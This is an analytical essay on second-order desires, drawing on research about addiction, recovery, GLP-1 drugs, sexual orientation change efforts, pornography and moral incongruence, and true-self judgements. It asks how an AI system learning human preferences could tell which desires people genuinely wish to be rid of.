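Frankfurt's unwilling addict rejects the drug even as he takes it. *Addiction and autonomy* (Henden, 2023) compares him with an addict described by the philosopher Neil Levy. While the drug is some way off, Levy's addict judges that it would be better to abstain. As the chance to use it gets closer, she decides that using it is better, and she takes it willingly. If a system asked the two addicts whether they wanted to be using the drug when they had it in hand, Frankfurt's would sincerely say no and Levy's would sincerely say yes.

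Henden reports growing agreement that cravings don't remove the ability to choose, since addicts respond to incentives and many quit voluntarily. Robinson and Berridge accept this but still call some addiction compulsive. They compare it to starvation, when thoughts of food take over and a person may resist eating once or twice but rarely every time. They write that this sort of compulsion "distorts the mechanisms of choice and carries choice with it", which sounds more like Levy's addict than Frankfurt's.

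The same person could be like each of them on different days. Dill and Holton divide self-control into three stages: deciding what would be best, forming an intention and carrying it out. Signs of a drug capture addicts' attention, so a craving could bias a user's judgement while she is deciding. On another day she might judge it best to abstain, resolve to do so, and then use the drug anyway. The young adults in the Würzburg study likewise gave in to some of the everyday desires they were trying to resist.

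Henden thinks that many addicts fit neither description because they truly want to take drugs. He cites a US government estimate that in 2006, 21.1 million people needed treatment for substance use but weren't getting it, and that only 4.5% of them thought they needed it. The figure suggests that Frankfurt's unwilling addict is a poor model of the typical user, but it leaves out everyone already in treatment, and a person can hate her craving without thinking that she needs treatment. Henden also discusses the philosophers Steve Matthews and Jeanette Kennett, who argue that many addicts share other people's idea of a good life but have stopped believing that they can have one. Such a person doesn't try to quit or ask for help, so her survey answers might be the same as those of someone who is happy with the drug.

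The Chennai drivers were more likely to choose sobriety pay when sober, which offers some support for Levy's account. *Altered States* (2007), by Gary Badger, George Loewenstein and colleagues, reports a better-controlled experiment, which Jarrett describes in *Addicts underestimate the power of their own craving* (2007). Over eight weeks, 13 people who had given up heroin and were taking the substitute buprenorphine chose between sums of money and an extra dose. They would get the extra dose in five days, when their next regular dose would be overdue. Sometimes they chose just before taking their current dose, when they were craving it, and sometimes just after.

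They put a median value of $60 on the extra dose when they were craving and $35 when they weren't, even though it was the same dose at the same future time, when they could expect to be craving again. When they were craving and could have the extra dose at once, they valued it at $75.

The patients who valued the dose at $35 had just taken their medication. They were predicting what a dose would be worth to someone who badly needed one, and they probably guessed too low. Badger and colleagues concluded that addicts underestimate the effects of going without when they aren't going without. So $35 may not be what the dose was really worth to them, with craving adding the rest. The sample was also small and probably unusual. *Deprivation Has Inconsistent Effects on Delay Discounting* describes a closely related buprenorphine study in which 13 people finished and another 13 dropped out, because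 they didn't come back or couldn't provide drug-free urine samples.

Craving seems to make people value things they associate with a drug more, rather than everything. In *A neuroeconomic signature of opioid craving*, Biernacki, Lopez-Guzman and colleagues (2021) asked 29 methadone patients to bid up to $15 for snacks and household goods, some of which reminded them of using drugs. The patients bid in two sessions, one soon after a dose and the other about a day after a dose, though six completed only one session. When they craved opioids more, they bid more for the items they associated with drugs, but not for other items they found equally desirable. Bad moods didn't account for the difference.

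These two experiments show that craving changes what people will pay, which is less than Levy claims. A patient could offer $75 for a dose because she has come to think that taking it is a good idea, as Levy's addict would, or she could offer it while hating that she wants the dose. To tell which, someone would have to ask her during the craving whether she wished she didn't want it.

### Regretting the first cigarette

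Many smokers regret having started. *Regretting Ever Starting to Smoke* (Nayak, Pechacek and colleagues, 2017) uses a 2014 national US survey in which 1,331 smokers were asked, "If you had it to do over again, would you start smoking cigarettes?" The paper counts "no" as regret, and 71.5% gave that answer. About 21% didn't know, and about 8% said they would start again.

Earlier US surveys found that 91% of smokers in 2004 and 85% in 2010 regretted starting. Nayak and colleagues suggest that part of the difference between those figures and their own comes from the method, since the earlier surveys used a five-point scale and at least one was conducted by telephone.

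Half of the smokers who regretted starting considered themselves very addicted, compared with a quarter of those who didn't regret it. Smokers with regret were also more likely to plan to quit and to have tried in the past year. But 62% of all the smokers hadn't tried to quit in the past year, so at least a third of all the smokers must have regretted starting and not recently tried to quit.

A smoker can consistently regret starting and choose to keep smoking. She would have lost very little by never starting, but stopping now might mean weeks of misery and the loss of something she enjoys every day. In Becker and Murphy's account, a rational smoker whose life had turned out unluckily could regret her first cigarette and still choose to smoke today. Nayak and colleagues found that people who had started without much thought were more likely to regret it, so a smoker could answer "no" just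 because she thinks she was a careless teenager. Regret about starting doesn't show whether she objects to the craving she has now.

A learner that used regret to find unwanted desires could also miss some. A man who met his wife while sharing a lighter outside a bar might say that, given the choice again, he would still start smoking, yet want the craving gone by the end of the week.

### A shopping record and a midnight message

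Suppose a system knows only that a man buys a bottle of rum every other day. He may be sensitised, grieving, present-focused or content. The system should therefore be less sure how much he values rum than it would be about bread if he spent the same amount on that, but it has no grounds yet for thinking that he wants to stop wanting rum. More detail would help a little. If he buys rum mainly when his route home takes him past a certain bar, a cue may be triggering the desire. If he buys it when his back hurts, he may be treating the pain.

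Suppose a woman recovering from heroin addiction asks an AI assistant to unblock her dealer's number and says she never really wanted to quit. If the assistant has seen nothing else from her, it can't tell whether a craving has temporarily changed her judgement or whether she is taking back a promise she made to please her family. Badger's patients valued a future dose far more highly while they were craving, so the strength of her wish now is a poor guide to what she will want next week. An earlier request to keep the number blocked wouldn't settle the question either, since she may have made it when she had forgotten how bad withdrawal feels.

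The opposite message would be more persuasive. If she wrote at the height of a craving that she wished she didn't want heroin, she would be objecting to the desire when it was strongest. Even then, she might mainly want the withdrawal sickness to end, which another dose would also achieve. The assistant could ask her again the next day, once the craving had passed, and give her answer more weight if it hadn't changed.

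## What people endorse after the desire has weakened

People who have recovered from an addiction have lived with a strong desire and perhaps also without it, so they seem well placed to say what a drinker or a smoker would endorse on reflection. If a former drinker says she is glad she no longer wants to drink, a learner might use her answer to predict what current drinkers would say if they knew what she knows.

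That forecast could be wrong if she has stopped drinking but still wants to, or if she would have approved of whatever kind of person she had become.

### How people recover

In 1971 President Nixon feared that soldiers who had become addicted to heroin in Vietnam would stay addicted at home, and his drug adviser commissioned the researcher Lee Robins to find out whether they did. *Lee Robins' studies of heroin use among US Vietnam veterans* (Hall and Weier, 2016) reviews her results. About 34% of a random sample of enlisted men had used heroin in Vietnam, and about 20% had used it heavily enough to have withdrawal symptoms for two days or more. In the 8 to 12 months after they came home, 10% of the men used heroin and just under 1% became addicted again.

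The 1% is a share of all the veterans, most of whom had never been addicted. Of the men who had been, nearly half used heroin at least once after their return, and 12% became addicted again within three years, according to *What the Infamous Heroin Study Said*, an essay that quotes Robins's 1977 paper at length. That is still low compared with American follow-up studies from before her work, in which more than 90% of treated heroin addicts went back to the drug within a year.

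The essay concludes that most of the veterans no longer wanted heroin, though a man could have had all their reasons for not using it and still wanted it. The men said they stayed off it mainly because they feared addiction, illness and arrest, and because their friends and families strongly disapproved. Heroin also cost more at home, where a street bag of 10% purity was $20, than in Vietnam, where $6 a day had bought it pure. At 10% purity, injecting was the most efficient way to use it.

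Robins did ask about the desire itself. Among former addicts who had taken no narcotic for two years, a quarter said they had felt like taking one and only 4% reported a real craving. This is good evidence that the desire can fade along with the behaviour. But she asked only these men, so if strong cravings had driven some of the others back to heroin, the 4% is too low for the whole group. Some men may also have replaced one desire with another. Three years on, over a third of the veterans had a serious drinking problem, and the men who had used heroin in Vietnam were especially likely to have one. Hall and Weier think some of these men were heavy drinkers who had turned to heroin while the army limited their access to alcohol.

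Recovery is common among civilians too. *Probability and predictors of remission from life-time nicotine, alcohol, cannabis or cocaine dependence* (Lopez-Quintero et al., 2011) estimated how many people who become dependent on a drug eventually stop being dependent, using interviews with a national sample of 43,093 American adults.

| Drug | Share who eventually recover | Years until half have recovered |
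|---|---|---|
| Nicotine | 83.7% | 26 |
| Alcohol | 90.6% | 14 |
| Cannabis | 97.2% | 6 |
| Cocaine | 99.2% | 5 |

Recovery here means only that a person no longer meets the criteria for dependence. A woman who used to drink a bottle of wine a night and now has two glasses on Saturdays could count, even if she looks forward to them all week.

Heyman (2013), in *Addiction and Choice*, fitted curves to the same data and found that a roughly constant share of the people still dependent recovered each year, however long they had been dependent. If that share is r, the proportion still dependent after t years is

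(1 − r)ᵗ

By his estimates, half of cocaine addicts recover within 4 years and half of alcoholics within 16, so the yearly recovery rate, r, is about 16% for cocaine and 4% for alcohol. If only an unusual kind of person could recover, this rate should fall as those people left the group, but it doesn't fall in these data. That matters for whether former addicts can speak for current ones.

In at least one group, however, it did. Researchers in the Australian Treatment Outcome Study followed people with heroin dependence for 18 to 20 years. *Patterns and Predictors of Heroin Use, Remission, and Psychiatric Health* reports that the share who had used heroin in the past month fell from 98.7% to 24.4%, but all of that fall came in the first 11 years. The quarter who were still using may well have differed from the rest in how much they wanted heroin or what else they had to live for.

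Many people recover from alcohol or drug problems without treatment or other organized support. *Prevalence, Pathways, and Predictors of Recovery from Drug and Alcohol Problems* (Kelly, Bergman and colleagues, 2017) reports results from the US National Recovery Study, which asked a national sample whether they used to have a problem with alcohol or drugs but no longer did. An estimated 9.1% of American adults, about 22 million people, would say yes. Only 53.9% of them had ever used treatment, medication, a mutual-help group such as Alcoholics Anonymous, or another support service. In Britain, *The UK National Recovery Survey* (Day, Manitsa and colleagues, 2024) asked 2,061 people a similar question by telephone, and 5% said they had overcome such a problem. Respondents decided for themselves what counted as a problem, so both surveys probably include many people whose problems were fairly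 mild.

The American survey also asked how many serious attempts people had made before they succeeded. The mean was 5.35 and the median was 2. The mean is much higher because a few people reported dozens of attempts, some as many as 100, so the median is the better guide to a typical person who recovers. Neither number describes people who are still trying, since they couldn't have answered yes to the first question.

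About 13% of those who had recovered reported no serious attempt to quit. Some may have lost the habit when they changed jobs or had children. A learner that took the lack of an attempt as a sign of contentment would have misread at least some of these people, who now describe what they were doing as a problem.

### Whether they are better off

*Beyond Abstinence* (Kelly, Greene and Bergman, 2018) compared people in the same survey who had resolved their problems at different times. Happiness and self-esteem were lower among people some months into recovery than among those just starting, and began to rise again after about a year. Wellbeing then improved steeply until about the sixth year and more slowly after that. According to the Recovery Research Institute's *Increasing the years increases the happiness*, quality of life reached normal levels at around 15 years. The institute suggests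 that the early dip comes when people can think clearly enough to feel remorse about the past and worry about the future.

A system that asked a former drinker how things were going might therefore get a gloomy answer at eight months and a cheerful one at eight years. It should not treat the gloomy answer as a final judgment on giving up drink. The cheerful answer is also hard to interpret, because the researchers interviewed each person only once and compared people who had quit recently with people who had quit long ago. The second group was missing anyone who had quit long ago and then relapsed. Suppose 100 people stop drinking, and half rate their happiness at 4 out of 5 and half at 2, for an average of 3. If the unhappy half all go back to drinking, the average among those still in recovery rises to 4 without anyone becoming happier.

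Recovery also doesn't guarantee good mental health. *Is Recovery from Cannabis Dependence Possible?* reports that 72% of Canadians with a history of cannabis dependence were in remission, but only 43% of everyone with that history had positive mental health, compared with 74% of other Canadians. People with a history of dependence also had harder childhoods, less money and more depression, so cannabis may not explain the difference.

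A person can be better off without being glad that a desire has gone. Someone who has quit smoking may sleep better and cough less but still miss cigarettes every day. Kelly and colleagues measured quality of life, happiness, self-esteem, distress and the resources people had to support their recovery. None of those measures would show whether a person had lost the desire or was glad to have lost it.

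### Drugs that weaken the desire

GLP-1 drugs come closer to the imaginary pill that removes a craving and does nothing else. They imitate a gut hormone, and doctors prescribe them for diabetes and obesity under brand names such as Ozempic. Many users say the drugs quiet their "food noise", or persistent thoughts about eating. The September 2026 editorial *When weight-loss drugs reduce drinking* reports that researchers began testing them on drinkers after patients unexpectedly reported less interest in alcohol. *Ozempic-Like Drugs Could Have a Surprising Effect on Alcohol Cravings* (Öz, 2026) compares the experience to ordering a drink you would usually enjoy and then hardly wanting it.

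Hendershot and colleagues randomly assigned 48 people to semaglutide, the drug in Ozempic, or a placebo (*Once-Weekly Semaglutide in Adults With Alcohol Use Disorder*, 2025). Weekly craving fell more on semaglutide. The estimated effect was −0.39 (95% confidence interval −0.73 to −0.06), so the true effect could be substantial or close to nothing. People on the drug also drank less on the days when they drank (−0.41, interval −0.73 to −0.09), but there was no evidence that they drank on fewer days. Perhaps they wanted to start drinking about as much as before, but had less desire to continue after a few drinks.

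Among participants who smoked, those on semaglutide also cut down on cigarettes faster than those on the placebo. That is good for anyone who wanted to smoke less, but the drug's effect doesn't depend on whether people like having the desire it weakens. A woman who took it to drink less might also lose interest in the one cigarette she enjoys after dinner.

A larger trial at the University of Colorado tested semaglutide tablets. *Glucagon-like peptide 1 receptor agonists in substance use disorders*, a review of registered trials, lists 135 participants, with the change in craving when people encounter reminders of alcohol as the main outcome. The university announced in *Can Oral Semaglutide Reduce Alcohol Use?* (CU Anschutz, 2026) that participants on the drug had fewer heavy drinking days. Hedrih's *Semaglutide might reduce how much people with alcohol use disorder drink* (2026) describes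 what seems to be the same trial. He reports that semaglutide missed its main target and did not eliminate craving in the laboratory. Participants did not drink less often, but they had fewer heavy drinking days and fewer alcohol-related problems. If this is the Colorado trial, the drug improved people's drinking more than it reduced their craving.

An earlier trial of another GLP-1 drug, exenatide, had roughly the opposite result. The drug reduced the brain's response to pictures and other reminders of alcohol but did not reduce drinking overall. A third drug, dulaglutide, cut weekly alcohol consumption by about 29% relative to a placebo after 12 weeks, according to *Glucagon-like Peptide-1 Receptor Agonists and Alcohol Use Outcomes*. These results don't yet show that a GLP-1 drug can reliably remove the desire to drink. The editorial also leaves open whether the benefits come from changes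 in the brain's reward system, from weight loss or from the treatment making alcohol unpleasant. A man who avoids beer because it now makes him feel sick may still wish he could enjoy one.

The registered outcomes of the Colorado trial cover craving, drinks per day, heavy drinking days and brain activity, but not whether people were glad to want alcohol less. Users' reports that they hardly want a drink don't show this either. Someone who shares a bottle of wine with her sister every Friday might be relieved to lose the craving, or might enjoy Fridays less. If she stopped taking the drug, a learner couldn't infer that she wanted the craving back, because she might have stopped over nausea or the price.

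### Why changed people tend to approve

Even if a researcher did ask, and nearly everyone said they were glad, we should hesitate before accepting their answer. *The Desire Machine*, a philosophy paper, describes a machine that alters people's brains so that they want everything that actually happens. Its users have no frustrated desires and feel wonderful, but they never try to change anything, and they sink into lethargy. They would still say they were glad to have used the machine.

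The paper argues against the theory that a person is well off to the extent that her desires are satisfied, which implies that everyone should use the machine. An AI system that relied on people's approval after the fact would reach the same conclusion, because it could satisfy them perfectly by changing their desires to match whatever it had already provided.

Judging a change by the desires a person had beforehand avoids this, but it rules out too much. A child who wants to be an astronaut would object to growing into an adult who doesn't care about space, because that adult will do nothing to become one. By this standard, almost every change of desire is a mistake, including the ordinary ones that come with age.

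Another possibility is to approve of changes that make a person's desires fit together better. One rule of this kind is that people should not want something while also wanting not to want it. The smoker breaks this rule, and she could satisfy it either by losing the craving or by no longer minding it, like Frankfurt's willing addict. The rule gives no reason to prefer one over the other. *The Desire Machine* adds that a person with no desires at all would be perfectly coherent, though hardly anyone would want to be like her.

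The paper's own solution is that satisfying a desire does a person more good the more its object is worth wanting. The machine fails by this standard because its users come to want every injustice that occurs. What is worth wanting can vary between individuals, as dog food is worth wanting for a dog and not for its owner. But a learner would need some view of what is worth wanting to apply this standard, and people proposed extrapolating human wishes partly to avoid building such a view into an AI system.

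Recovery is much less drastic than the machine, but it can have a milder form of the same effect, since people often stop wanting what they can't have. A man whose doctor has told him that another drink could kill him may decide after a year or two that he never much liked whisky. He may be right, or he may believe it because it makes the doctor's orders easier to accept.

The strength of later approval as evidence depends on how often people would also approve of a bad change. Suppose, purely for illustration, that 90% of people approve after a change that was good for them and 80% approve after one that was bad for them. If a learner starts out thinking that a change is equally likely to be good or bad, hearing that someone approves should raise its estimate that the change was good only to

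0.9 / (0.9 + 0.8) ≈ 53%

Disapproval would tell it more. It would lower the estimate to 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.2), or about 33%.

People don't approve of every change in their desires. Most American smokers regret having started, although smoking gave them a desire that they can satisfy every day. That is a reason to think the real figure for bad changes may be well below 80%. But smokers have coughs, bills and warning labels to remind them of the harm the change did. Someone who has lost a desire, such as a love of music, may have nothing to remind her of it.

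### Asking from both sides

Random assignment would remove one of these difficulties, which is that people who recover without treatment, or who choose to take a drug, may be the ones most likely to be pleased with the result. In a trial, researchers could ask everyone whether they were pleased, including people on the placebo and people who dropped out. Asking the dropouts matters because there can be many of them. *Searching for New Pharmacological Treatments of Alcohol Use Disorder (AUD)* reports that 127 patients entered the exenatide trial and 58 completed it. If 50 of those 58 had said they were glad to crave alcohol less, that would have been 86% of the people who finished but only 39% of those who started.

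Random assignment would not show what is wrong with the desire machine, though, because everyone assigned to enter it would still come out delighted.

Asking the same people beforehand would help more. If a woman who still craves wine says she would like to be rid of the craving, and six months later says she is glad it has gone, her approval can't be just a product of the change. If she had said beforehand that she liked wanting wine, her later approval would be much weaker evidence. She might have discovered that life was better without the craving, or she might have stopped caring about something she used to value. Even agreement before and after isn't conclusive, because someone ashamed of a harmless desire could want to lose it and be relieved when it went.

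The most informative test would be to let the desire return and then ask whether the person wants to lose it again. GLP-1 drugs make this possible in principle, because people can stop taking them. A woman whose craving for wine had come back would be judging with the craving in place, while remembering life without it. People who had spent a year in the desire machine would probably fail this test. Once their old desires returned, they would remember a year of accepting everything without attempting anything, and few would be likely to go back in.

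A yes from her would be more useful than a no, because she would be asking for the drug despite her craving. A no might only mean that she wanted a drink. Researchers would have to supply the drug free and account for its other effects, since she might want it back only to keep her weight down.

Relapse sometimes approximates an experiment that nobody could ethically run, in which researchers restore a person's heroin addiction to see what the person thinks of it. A man who stops drinking for a year, starts again and then stops a second time has made his second decision with the desire present and with some experience of living sober. At least half the people in the National Recovery Study had made two or more serious attempts, so many of them may have been in his position. But the survey didn't record how long each attempt lasted or whether the craving had faded before the attempt ended,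 so some of them may have had the craving the whole time they were abstinent.

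## When the wish to change comes from shame or social pressure

A woman who injects heroin every day wishes she didn't want it. A man whose parents taught him that homosexuality is wrong is attracted to a friend, and desperately wishes he weren't. In Jeffrey's notation, both wishes have the form (A ≻ S) ≻ (S ≻ A), since each person would rather be someone who preferred to abstain. A rule that a learner should give unwanted desires less weight would therefore apply to his attraction as well as her craving.

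Many people would accept that conclusion for her and reject it for him. They may be right that he wouldn't endorse his wish on reflection, but then they need to explain why she would endorse hers. They can't just answer that heroin is bad and loving men isn't, because one reason for asking what people endorse was to avoid building such judgements into an AI system.

We could ask instead what each wish depends on. Suppose chemists invented a form of heroin that cost nothing, harmed nobody's health and left people free to work and look after their children. The woman would probably be much less bothered by wanting it, because she objects to what the craving does to the rest of her life. The man's attraction may interfere only with his effort to be good. If he stopped believing that homosexuality was wrong, he might no longer object to it.

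This difference is real but smaller than it looks, because each wish would weaken if a belief changed. The main contrast is that a doctor can check her belief about heroin, while nobody can check his belief about right and wrong in the same way. His attraction to men may also threaten things he cares about, such as his marriage or his place in his church. Or he may live in a small town with few other gay men and think he would be less lonely if he liked women. He could then wish the attraction away without thinking it wrong.

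### Trying to change an attraction

Many people in his position have tried to change. A task force of the American Psychological Association reviewed the research in 2009 and found that no recent study was good enough to establish whether efforts to reduce same-sex attraction work or are safe. The task force still thought such efforts were unlikely to work, and concluded that some people who tried had come to harm.

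Lefevor, Rosik and colleagues (2026), in *A Preregistered, Prospective, Longitudinal Examination*, tried to do better. The research team included conservatives and liberals, and religious and nonreligious people. They surveyed 315 American adults in 2022 and again in 2024. All were current or former members of the Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints, and nearly all were gay, bisexual or otherwise attracted to their own sex. About three quarters had at some point tried to reduce, change or eliminate their same-sex attractions, behaviour or orientation. Most efforts of this kind are made without a therapist, for example by praying, avoiding people one is attracted to, or setting oneself strict rules.

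In 2022, 43 of the participants were still trying or had stopped within the past year. Their attraction to their own sex was about as strong as the other participants' (6.1 against 6.0 on a seven-point scale). But they went to church more, held more traditional beliefs about sexuality, and scored much higher on a six-point scale of wanting to be exclusively heterosexual (3.7 against 2.0). That scale nearly measures a second-order desire, but someone who only resents how others treat him might also agree with one of its statements, that it is unfair to have such attractions. The strength of each person's attraction would not have been enough for a learner to predict who wanted to lose it.

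Two years later, attraction had hardly changed in either group, but only 16 of the 43 were still trying to change. The group's average wish to be heterosexual had fallen from 3.7 to 3.4. Lefevor and colleagues didn't ask why people stopped trying. Some may have decided there was nothing wrong with them, while others may have concluded that trying was useless but would still take a pill that worked.

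*What Sexual Orientation Change Efforts Change* (Sullins, 2024) offers some contrary evidence. Of 72 men who had completed such efforts, 23 reported moving from mostly homosexual to mostly heterosexual attraction. The 72 men were extremely religious volunteers describing their own past. Lefevor and colleagues suggest that people who hope to change are more likely to say they have, so they asked about current attraction on both occasions instead. They also allow that some reported changes may be shifts within a bisexual orientation. Change may happen for some people, but a man who begins trying has no good reason to expect it.

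People who were trying to change also seemed to be more depressed. In 2022, they scored 9.7 on a 27-point depression scale, compared with 6.9 for the others. Two years later, when most had stopped trying, the scores were 7.8 and 5.9. The two groups had similar levels of suicidal thoughts and behaviour. Nobody had measured depression before the efforts began, so it's possible that unhappy people were more likely to try. The sample was 94% white, 43% of those surveyed in 2022 didn't return, and most participants already called themselves gay, lesbian, bisexual or queer. People who reject such labels and keep trying to change are probably underrepresented.

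Researchers disagree more sharply about suicide. Meyer and Blosnich (2022) recount that in a nationally representative US sample, people who had gone through change efforts had about twice the odds of ever having considered suicide. In *Absence of behavioral harm following non-efficacious sexual orientation change efforts*, Sullins (2022) objected that the figure might include suicidal thoughts from before the efforts started, and reported finding no later harm to behaviour when he reanalysed the data. Meyer and Blosnich reply, in a commentary of the same title, that his way of separating what happened before the efforts from what happened after is flawed. Because the survey asked people only afterwards, neither side can use it to settle the order of events very well.

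Lefevor and colleagues note that people who have given up these efforts may remember them as especially damaging, while those still trying may find them quite helpful. Some religious participants in earlier studies reported benefits, including more support from others and greater self-acceptance. Later regret is therefore open to the same doubt as a former drinker's later approval, since both judgements may depend on how the person's attempt to change turned out.

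### Feeling addicted to pornography

Disapproval can also change how people describe a desire. Psychologists use the term "moral incongruence" for a conflict between what people do and what they think is right, and have studied it most in people who watch pornography.

*Moral Disapproval and Perceived Addiction to Internet Pornography* (Grubbs, Wilt and colleagues, 2018) followed two samples over time. People who morally disapproved of pornography were more likely to feel addicted to it, both at the time and later. The amount they watched was only weakly related to feeling addicted later (correlations of 0.13 and 0.11, either of which could be zero). *Addiction or Transgression?* (Grubbs, Lee and colleagues, 2020), which used a nationally representative sample, found that religious people watched less, but that feeling addicted increased more steeply with viewing among them than among other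 people. In *The Relationship Between Sexual Compulsivity, Emotional and Spiritual Distress*, Hotchkiss (2021) studied 464 people who had sought an online assessment for pornography addiction. The nonreligious people spent more time watching, but the religious people scored as more compulsive.

In larger studies, the amount of use plays a bigger role. Bőthe, Michaud and colleagues (2026), in *A global investigation of the Moral Incongruence Model of Pornography Use*, analysed answers from nearly 67,000 people across 34 countries. How often people watched pornography was moderately to strongly related to having problems with it or feeling addicted to it, while religiosity was only weakly related. Moral disapproval mattered mainly by strengthening the link with use, so the same amount of watching was associated with more problems among people who thought it was wrong.

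*Symptom-based and self-identified pornography involvement* (Széll, Pócs and colleagues, 2026) compared the symptoms that 8,705 adults in Hungary reported with whether they considered themselves addicted. Of the 270 who called themselves addicted, 44% reported fewer than four of ten symptoms, such as craving or failed attempts to cut down. Of the people who reported four or more, 64% didn't consider themselves addicted. Religiosity did not predict who used the label, which seems to count against the idea that disapproval leads people to use it. However, the study did not measure moral disapproval, and the average participant scored 2 out of 10 for following religious norms, so there may have been too few devout people to detect an effect.

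Suppose a man watches pornography once a month, thinks it is a sin and says he is addicted. He probably does wish he didn't want to watch it, so his statement is decent evidence of an unwanted desire but poor evidence of an addiction. A system that took "addicted" literally might apply the theory of incentive sensitisation and conclude that some abnormal process had inflated his desire. But as far as anyone can tell, his desire is of ordinary strength and he objects to it unusually strongly.

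*Profiles of problematic pornography use and religiosity-based moral incongruence* challenges the assumption that people with religious objections to their own pornography use are especially distressed or especially likely to seek treatment. Some people seem to live with a desire they disapprove of without much distress, and an AI system that treated them all as victims of shame would misjudge them.

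### Wishing away hunger

Anorexia is a less divisive example than religion or sexuality, because nearly everyone would agree that the second-order desire is the mistake. A woman with anorexia may sincerely wish, for years, that she never felt hungry. She may have tried to ignore her hunger, hidden it from her family and felt proud on days when it was faint. Her wish to be rid of her hunger is as convincing as the wish of Frankfurt's unwilling addict to be rid of his craving, if we judge both by the same standards.

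Appetite-suppressing drugs exist, so a system could help the anorexic woman lose her hunger, which could kill her. Hunger keeps her alive, and she needs it for almost everything else she might want to do. The comparison with harmless heroin gives the right result here. The heroin user's craving damages the rest of her life, whereas the anorexic woman would be harmed by losing her hunger. A system would need to know her weight and history to distinguish her request from that of a healthy person who is tired of thinking about food.

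A diagnosis alone doesn't settle whether a learner should take someone's wish to be rid of a desire at face value. A woman who binges in secret may wish to be rid of the cravings that set off her binges, and her doctor may agree. A woman with anorexia also has an eating disorder and wants to be rid of a desire for food, but a learner should take the first woman's wish much closer to face value.

### Which desire observers call the real one

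People often explain the difference between the heroin user and the gay man by saying that only his desire is really part of who he is. Both of them reject their desires, so the traditional philosophical view that a desire is alien to a person if she rejects it can't fully explain the difference. Psychologists have therefore studied how observers decide which desires belong to someone's "true self", or who the person is deep down.

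Newman, Bloom and Knobe (2014) found that observers are more likely to see a person's true self in behaviour they consider good than in behaviour they consider bad. *The True Self*, a review of this research by Strohminger, Knobe and Newman, reports that liberals think homosexual urges are part of a person's true self and conservatives think they aren't.

*Revisiting the link between true-self and morality* (Lee and Feldman, 2025) supports the main findings. In the study, 803 Americans read about people who had changed and rated, on a nine-point scale, how far each change came from something deep within the person. Some changes suited conservative values, such as a change from homosexuality to heterosexuality, and others suited liberal values, such as a sexist becoming egalitarian. Conservatives gave the conservative changes an average of 6.6 and the liberal ones 5.6, while liberals gave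 the conservative changes 4.9 and the liberal ones 6.1. The preference for good changes isn't universal, though. In a separate set of eight non-political examples, more people saw a boss's true self in a change for the worse than in a change for the better.

Joshua Knobe, a philosopher who worked on the original experiments, discusses three cases in *Second-Order Desires Are Not What Matters* (2024). In the first, a woman called Sandra craves heroin and wishes she didn't, and most people say the craving isn't her true self. In the second, Sandra is repelled by heroin but wishes she weren't, because all her friends use it and she wants to fit in. People don't conclude that this aversion is alien to her, even though she rejects it. In the third, Sandra keeps staying up to read about one university subject, although she always decides, on reflection, that she should study another. Observers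 have no reason to think either subject better. Knobe says most people see the subject she is drawn to, and wishes she weren't, as closer to her true self.

He concludes that observers see the craving as not truly Sandra's because it is for heroin, and that her own rejection of it doesn't affect their judgement. The last study in *Addiction, Identity, Morality* (Earp, Skorburg and colleagues, 2019) suggests that this goes a little too far. In it, 636 people read about Jim, whose character improved or deteriorated after he took a medication. In some versions he had wanted to become that sort of person, and in others he had wanted the opposite. Participants rated how far he had moved from his true self, from 0 to 100. Becoming bad rather than good added 26 points to the rating, and becoming someone he hadn't wanted to be added 14. So observers did care what Jim wanted, but they cared more about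 whether they approved of the result.

Such judgements may have little to do with the person concerned. The Dish's *The True Self* (2011) describes Knobe's discussion of Mark Pierpont, who was committed to the idea that gay people could stop being gay. People who value gay relationships tend to see his attraction to men as the real him, while others tend to see his faith that way. The writer Noah Millman objected to both answers. He suspected that Pierpont saw his real self as the one in conflict, because both the desire and the repression came from him.

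These findings should concern anyone building an AI system to discount unwanted desires. Developers often train AI systems on the judgements of human raters, who might read a person's messages and mark which of his desires the system should serve. If the raters judge as the participants in these experiments did, they will tend to reject desires they disapprove of and believe they are respecting his deeper wishes. The participants judged people's true selves rather than what a system should do, so the bias could be weaker in practice. But raters would have trouble noticing it, because in familiar cases such as heroin addiction, the person who has the desire disapproves of it too.

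Comparing liberal and conservative raters would expose some of this bias, but not the bias that both groups share. Knobe's reversed case suggests a better check. A developer could give raters pairs of stories in which the person's wish to change is equally strong and sincere, but most people dislike the desire in one story and admire the desire in the other. If raters discount a craving for heroin but not an aversion to it, they are relying on their own view of heroin. That view may well be correct, but the developer should then admit that the system is using it.

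### When everyone else is using it

Social pressure can also create the desire itself. A student may open TikTok every evening mainly because her friends will be talking about it the next day.

In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (2023), the economist Leonardo Bursztyn and his colleagues tried to measure this with more than 1,000 American college students. They first asked how much each student would accept to deactivate their TikTok or Instagram account for four weeks while other students kept theirs. The average was $59 for TikTok and $47 for Instagram. When they asked about deactivating everyone's accounts, including the student's own, students would on average *pay* $28 for TikTok and $10 for Instagram.

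A learner that relied on revealed preference would use only the first set of answers and conclude that TikTok benefits the average student by $59 a month. The second set shows that much of this money would compensate her for being left out if she alone lost the app, and that she would be better off if everyone lost it.

These students haven't said they wish they didn't want to use TikTok. One of them might enjoy every minute and still think her college would be better without it. Even if she did object to the desire, discounting it could backfire. An assistant that quietly hid the app from her would leave her out of her friends' conversations, which is what she wanted $59 to put up with. It might do more good by helping her and her friends agree on a month off together.

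### Deciding which wishes to trust

A system might set aside a wish to be rid of a desire if the wish depends on a false belief. This works when someone can check the belief. If a woman at a dangerously low weight wants to be rid of her hunger because she thinks she is fat, she is mistaken, though telling her so may not change her mind. If a man keeps trying to change his orientation because he has heard that prayer usually works within a year, the system can tell him what Lefevor and colleagues found. He may then stop trying but still wish to change.

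The rule is much less useful for the belief that homosexuality is a sin. A system that counted this belief as either true or false would be taking a side in a religious dispute. Yudkowsky's proposal to act on what people would want if they "knew more" has the same problem, because somebody has to decide what counts as knowing.

Another approach is to ask whether the wish would survive if the pressure went away. If the man would no longer want to lose his attraction after moving to a city where nobody minded it, the wish seems to belong more to his neighbours than to him. But the same test would discount some wishes that most people respect. Many of the soldiers who gave up heroin after Vietnam said they stayed off it partly because their friends and families disapproved so strongly. Some wishes could also pass the test when they shouldn't. A woman with anorexia may go on wanting to be rid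 of her hunger when she lives alone and nobody comments on her body.

There is also no obvious setting free of social pressure. Lefevor and colleagues point out that someone may reject change efforts partly to fit in with a same-sex relationship or more accepting religious beliefs, just as someone else may pursue them to fit in with a traditional church. A person who leaves one community for another may only be facing different pressures. Her wish to change is more convincing if it lasts through the move, but if her opinion changes, that doesn't show which one was better.

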